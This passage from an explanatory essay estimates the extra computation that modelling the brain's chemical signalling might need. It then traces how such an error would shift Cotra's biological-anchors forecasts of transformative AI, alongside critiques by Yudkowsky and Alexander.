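This is as much as Carlsmith's median for the whole brain, but 100 chemicals per neuron is probably too many. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap for copying brains in software, reports more than 200 known neuromodulators, but no neuron responds to all of them. With ten chemicals per neuron, the figure drops to 10¹⁴.

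The total could be much higher if receptors act separately at each synapse. A model that checks the local levels of ten chemicals whenever a spike arrives at a synapse, at 10 FLOPs per chemical, would need an extra 100 FLOPs each time. That adds 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in total, which matches Carlsmith's entire high budget for synaptic transmission. The estimate therefore depends more on whether a modulator changes the whole cell or each synapse separately than on how often neurons release it.

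Neither method works out where the chemicals go. A direct way to do so is to divide the brain into small cubes and calculate how much of each chemical moves between neighbouring cubes at every time step. The cost is:

FLOP/s ≈ (V/dx³) × (6D/dx²) × 100 chemicals × 10 FLOPs

Here V is the volume of the brain, dx is the width of each cube, and D is the diffusion coefficient, roughly 300 square micrometres per second for a small molecule in tissue. The first bracket is the number of cubes. The second is the number of time steps per second, each lasting dx²/(6D). With longer steps, the calculation could move more of a chemical out of a cube than the cube contained, making the results meaningless.

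| What the model calculates | Approximate FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| One level per chemical in each of 1,000 brain regions, ten times a second | 10⁷ |
| Diffusion between cubes 100 micrometres wide | 2.5 × 10¹¹ |
| Diffusion between cubes 10 micrometres wide | 2.5 × 10¹⁶ |
| Diffusion between cubes 1 micrometre wide | 2.5 × 10²¹ |

The computation required rises with the fifth power of the resolution. Halving the width of the cubes gives eight times as many cubes and requires four times as many steps, so the model needs 32 times as much computation. Making the cubes ten times narrower requires 100,000 times as much. At 10 micrometres the total is within Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and at 1 micrometre it is about 25,000 times the top of that range.

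The figure for the finest grid overstates the computation needed to model the brain's chemistry, because it includes unnecessary detail. Diffusion smooths out an uneven patch 10 micrometres across in a fraction of a second, and after that a coarse grid describes the chemical about as well as a fine one. Fine detail matters mainly near a release site just after a release, so a model could handle each release separately and ignore the empty space between them.

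Handling each dopamine release individually could take about 18,000 times less computation than tracking dopamine on a grid. Suppose dopamine's fine detail matters in one hundredth of the brain. Tracking it there on a 1-micrometre grid would take 2.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. If release sites are as dense as in the striatum simulation described earlier, with one site per 25 cubic micrometres, and each site releases dopamine about every four seconds, there would be 1.4 × 10¹¹ releases a second. At 100 FLOPs per release, handling them individually would take 1.4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

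Using regional averages would take even less computation and may be enough for chemicals that fill a region evenly, but the model would still have to calculate how each neuron responds.

### Sandberg and Bostrom's levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom set out 11 levels of detail at which a computer might emulate a brain. They estimate that emulating a human brain would take 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at the fourth level, a network of spiking neurons, and 10²⁵ FLOP/s at the sixth, which they call the metabolome. The metabolome level adds the concentrations of transmitters and of the products of metabolism in every small compartment of every cell.

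That ten-million-fold increase covers far more than neuromodulation, which already appears at the fifth level, along with ion channels and membrane currents. Much of the computation at the sixth level simulates chemistry inside cells. Sandberg and Bostrom also aim to reproduce the internal workings of a brain, ultimately a particular person's, which is more demanding than Carlsmith's goal of matching the brain's abilities. Even their spiking network, which leaves out this chemistry, needs ten times as much computing power as the top of Carlsmith's range.

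Most of the experts polled at a 2007 workshop thought that brain emulation would require a model between the fourth and sixth levels of detail. One participant, John Fiala, argued for the sixth or deeper, partly to capture the chemical messengers that carry a receptor's signal inside the cell.

The roadmap rates volume transmission as "somewhat likely" to be necessary and expects it to be moderately difficult to include, because a model would need the fine geometry of the spaces between cells. A coarse grid would be enough for nitric oxide, which passes through membranes and can spread 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres. Chemicals that tissue slows severely might need a grid with spacing close to the size of a neuron.

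Sandberg and Bostrom cite a simulation in which a single release of dopamine was detectable up to 20 micrometres away. More recent work puts the distance at a few micrometres at most, which makes a coarse grid less suitable for dopamine. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest calculating how far each of about 200 known signalling chemicals spreads, to find out which ones a model has to track in space. This could save a great deal of computation because, on the figures above, each chemical takes 2.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s on a 10-micrometre grid but only 2.5 × 10⁹ on a 100-micrometre one.

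Zanichelli and colleagues also propose finding out how much detail matters by building the most detailed model possible, then simplifying it step by step until its behaviour changes. They think the worm is probably the only animal now in common use whose nervous system researchers could model in that much detail, though they warn that the results may not carry over to mammals.

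## How an error would carry into biological-anchors forecasts

Carlsmith's estimate affects AI forecasts mainly through the work of his colleague Ajeya Cotra. In a summary for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Carlsmith explains that the hardware needed to run a system is related to the hardware needed to train it, and that Cotra was using his analysis to study when training might become feasible. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asks when a developer could first afford to train a "transformative" AI model, one whose impact would rival that of the Industrial Revolution.

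### From the brain to a date

Cotra's central estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. She expects a transformative model to need about ten times as much, 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, because the neural networks of 2020 seemed crude compared with a brain. She also cites a brief comparison by one of her advisers, Paul Christiano, who found that human technologies tend to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts.

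The next step is to estimate how many parameters the model has. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and they are roughly analogous to synapse strengths. In an ordinary network, each parameter is used in 1 to 100 FLOPs each time the network runs, and Cotra thinks 0.1 to 10 runs a second would be enough to keep up with a person. She settles on about 30 FLOP/s per parameter, which gives 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

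Bigger networks need more training data, so the cost of training is:

training FLOPs = F × H × K × P^α

F is the model's FLOPs per subjective second, which is the time the model takes to process as much as a person would in one second. P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of training examples, with α about 0.8. H is the effective horizon, roughly how many subjective seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. It may be about a second for predicting the next word and years for learning to master new skills. Cotra calls H her biggest source of uncertainty. Her median for short horizons is 32 seconds. With F at 10¹⁶ and about 3 × 10¹³ examples, F × H × K × P^α is 10¹⁶ × 32 × 3 × 10¹³ ≈ 10³¹ FLOPs.

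She combines six ways of getting from biology to a training cost, which she calls anchors, and gives each a probability.

| Anchor | How it uses the human brain's FLOP/s | Median training FLOPs | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, short horizon | Sets both F and P | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Sets both F and P | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Sets both F and P | 10³⁸ | 15% |
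| Genome | Sets F only | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Lifetime | Multiplied by a billion seconds, then adjusted | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Evolution | Not used | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are too low. The genome anchor sets the number of parameters at 7.5 × 10⁸, the number of bytes in human DNA. The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain does in its first 32 years, about 10²⁴ FLOPs. Cotra raises this a thousandfold, partly because AI models need far more experience than people do. She then rules out amounts of computation that companies could already afford, which pushes the median up to 10²⁸.

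The last step is to work out when somebody could pay for the training run, given cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, summarises the result as an 8% chance by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

### Carrying the error through

Cotra's formula has no separate term for neuromodulators, so any computation missing from the brain estimate is also missing from F and, in the neural network anchors, from P. She acknowledges that her long-horizon estimate could be too low, for example because the brain might be "much more powerful than we think", but she sees no strong reason to expect that.

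Because the model's parameter count (P) rises in proportion to its FLOP per second (F), training computation in the neural network anchors rises with F to the power 1.8. An extra 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for chemical signals would raise the brain estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by 10% and training computation by 19%. An extra 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would multiply the brain estimate by 11 and training computation by about 75.

How long that would delay the forecast depends on how fast affordable computation grows. Cotra assumed that after 2025 the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, spending on the largest training run would double every 2.5 years, and better algorithms would halve the computation required every 2 to 3.5 years (Hadshar 2023, *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*). If the algorithmic halving takes three years, these trends together produce growth of about 2.2 times a year. Alexander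 (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, puts the growth Cotra expected at 3.6 times a year and the growth measured since 2020 at 10.7 times a year.

| Extra brain FLOP/s | Rise in brain estimate (orders of magnitude) | Rise in training cost (orders of magnitude) | Delay at 2.2× a year | Delay at 3.6× a year | Delay at 10.7× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 0.04 | 0.07 | 3 months | 2 months | 1 month |
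| 10¹⁵ | 0.30 | 0.54 | 1.6 years | 1 year | 6 months |
| 10¹⁶ | 1.04 | 1.87 | 5.5 years | 3.4 years | 1.8 years |
| 10¹⁷ | 2.00 | 3.61 | 10.6 years | 6.5 years | 3.5 years |

The previous section's simpler models of the chemistry need 10¹⁵ FLOP/s or less. Only models that compute a separate response at every synapse, or track diffusion on a fine grid, fall in the bottom two rows.

Even for those models, these delays are probably overestimates. Cotra assumes that a network with more FLOP/s (F) has proportionally more parameters (P). But chemical signals make the brain do more work at each synapse without adding synapses, so there is no obvious reason for P to rise. If P stays fixed, training compute rises only in proportion to F. The delay from an extra 10¹⁶ FLOP/s then falls from 5.5 years to about 3 at the slowest growth rate, and from 1.8 years to about 1 at the fastest.

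Part of the error may also cancel out. Cotra checks her framework against animals and finds it plausible that the AI models of 2020 were somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice. If every animal's brain, including the bee's, does ten times as much computation as she assumed, a model that matches a bee would be using a tenth of the bee's computation. Artificial networks would then look more efficient than she thought, which would be a reason to drop her tenfold adjustment and leave the transformative model at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. This cancellation depends on the comparison with animals, which is very loose.

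The combined forecast would also move less than the table suggests, since some anchors respond weakly to the brain figure or not at all. According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra's combined distribution for training computation spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. However, she expects growth to slow eventually, and caps the fall in chip prices at about six orders of magnitude and spending at 1% of the largest country's GDP. If chip prices and spending reach those limits before the requirement is met, a higher requirement could push some of the probability past 2100.

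Other inputs matter more than the brain estimate. Hadshar ran Cotra's model with the median forecasts from a 2022 tournament of superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. The superforecasters expected spending to double only every 8.4 years and chip prices to halve every 4.1 years. Together with their forecast for algorithms, these answers moved the model's median date from about 2050 to about 2090, with the brain estimate unchanged.

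### The worm in the evolution anchor

The evolution anchor may be the most exposed to this omission, even though it doesn't use the human brain's FLOP/s. Cotra estimates how much computation all animal nervous systems have done since the first neurons appeared. Most of our ancestors over that time were probably tiny, so she treats the average one as a nematode worm, such as *C. elegans*. She assumes that 10²¹ of them were alive at any time, each doing 10,000 FLOP/s, for about 10¹⁶ seconds.

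Ten thousand FLOP/s is little more than one FLOP per second for each of the worm's roughly 7,500 synapses. The earlier illustration of peptide signalling in *C. elegans* came to about 3 million FLOP/s, or 300 times as much. Including peptide signalling would raise the anchor from 10⁴¹ to about 3 × 10⁴³ FLOPs. The illustration was generous, but a much lower estimate would still exceed 10,000 FLOP/s.

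Cotra notes that for early ancestors with very few neurons, simulating their DNA might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems. She left the evolution anchor high partly to make up for omissions like this, even though she saw ways researchers could improve on evolution.

Adding another two and a half orders of magnitude to this anchor changes the forecast little before 2100, because the anchor already required so much compute. Cotra describes the requirement as almost twenty orders of magnitude beyond what anyone could reasonably afford in 2020, and gives the anchor only 10% of the weight.

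### Should the brain figure count at all?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, rejects the whole approach. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) begins with an imaginary argument with the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose 1988 book *Mind Children* projected strong AI for about 2010. Yudkowsky considers the brain's computation very weak evidence of when AI will arrive, because a machine can use computation in a completely different way, and a new method could make the old calculation irrelevant. If he is right, a better estimate for neuromodulation would refine a number that the forecast should not be based on. Separately, Yudkowsky thought Cotra's dates were too late.

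Cotra's defenders reply that she never claimed AI would arrive by the route she modelled. Epoch AI describes training one enormous model as an unusually brute-force approach, so the date forecast for it can serve as a "soft upper bound", since a method that needs less computation might arrive sooner. This is reasonable, but it makes the omitted chemistry more relevant, because if leaving it out makes the estimate too low, the estimate is not much use as an upper bound.

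Carlsmith distinguishes matching the brain's abilities from copying its methods. To reproduce the effect of a drifting chemical, an engineer can store a number and let every unit read it. The compute needed to simulate diffusion would matter to the bound only if the diffusion did useful computation that no program could do with less compute.

Simulations of the worm C. elegans fall short because researchers lack measurements, not computing power. Their failure is therefore poor evidence that the human brain figure is too low, though some sceptics cite the difficulty of simulating even a worm as one reason to think the computing requirements are higher than Cotra estimated. The failure is better evidence that nobody yet knows how to write the software, which is a separate obstacle to AI that copies the brain.

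Their economic argument is stronger. To transform the economy, AI has to be cheap to run as well as possible to train, and an error in F raises the running cost proportionally. Hadshar reports that Cotra's 2022 update put the 2025 price of compute at 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs per dollar. At that price, a model running at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s costs about $9.50 an hour. If the brain estimate rose by 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and the tenfold adjustment stayed the same, the model would cost about $104 an hour. If chip prices then halved every 2.5 years, the cost would take about five years to fall to $25 an hour, unless better algorithms lowered it sooner.

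### How the forecast has fared

Cotra gave 2050 as her median date in 2020 and moved it to 2040 in 2022. Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks even 2040 now looks late, mainly because Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress. She expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the measured improvement was about 200%. She had relied mostly on a study of image-recognition networks, in which the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for a transformative model, but warned that she had spent less time on this than on any other part of the forecast.

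Other estimates of algorithmic progress are similar to Alexander's. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, lists three for language models, with halving times of six to eight months.

Progress of 200% a year instead of 30% makes a difference of about 0.36 orders of magnitude every year. After roughly five years, the total difference is as large as the effect of adding 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to the brain estimate, but in the opposite direction. The forecast date was too late, and allowing for more brain chemistry would have made it even later.

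Forecasters have kept using the framework. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI will speed up its own development, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox reran Davidson's model with Epoch AI's measurements of growth and got 2030. With growth that fast, a brain estimate 11 times larger would delay the forecast date by only about two years.

Alexander concludes that the structure of the forecast was sound and that its error came from one bad parameter. He points out that the extreme anchors roughly cancel, so using only the human brain with a horizon of hours to days gives nearly the same date. Critics of his review argue that averaging guesses helps only if the method that produced them has some connection to the truth, and they take the inclusion of nematodes as a sign that it doesn't. They also credit much of the recent progress to models that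 use more computation while answering, a change Cotra's formula did not cover and the kind of surprise Yudkowsky had warned about. Alexander acknowledges that change, which he dates to 2024, but considers it too small to explain the error.

Replacing the growth rates produces a much earlier date, so they explain most of the forecast's error. But the new date still depends on the old estimate of how much computation is needed, and nobody has tested that estimate. If transformative AI arrived around 2030, that would only weakly support the figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain, because an error in the horizon length could easily offset an error in that figure.

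### AI without the chemistry

When Alexander wrote in February 2026, AI systems were close to handling tasks that take a person a day. As of late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. None of the neural networks these agents run on simulates dopamine, peptides or the fluid between cells.

The success of language models shows that the tasks they perform don't require a model of diffuse chemistry. It is much weaker evidence about the brain. An artificial network can use ordinary multiplications to change how some of its units respond to others, so it may do part of what neuromodulators do without containing anything that resembles them. Language models also learn from vastly more text than any person reads, and this extra data may make up for the lack of something the brain does with chemistry. They would work equally well whether modeling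 the brain's chemical signals took 10¹² or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.
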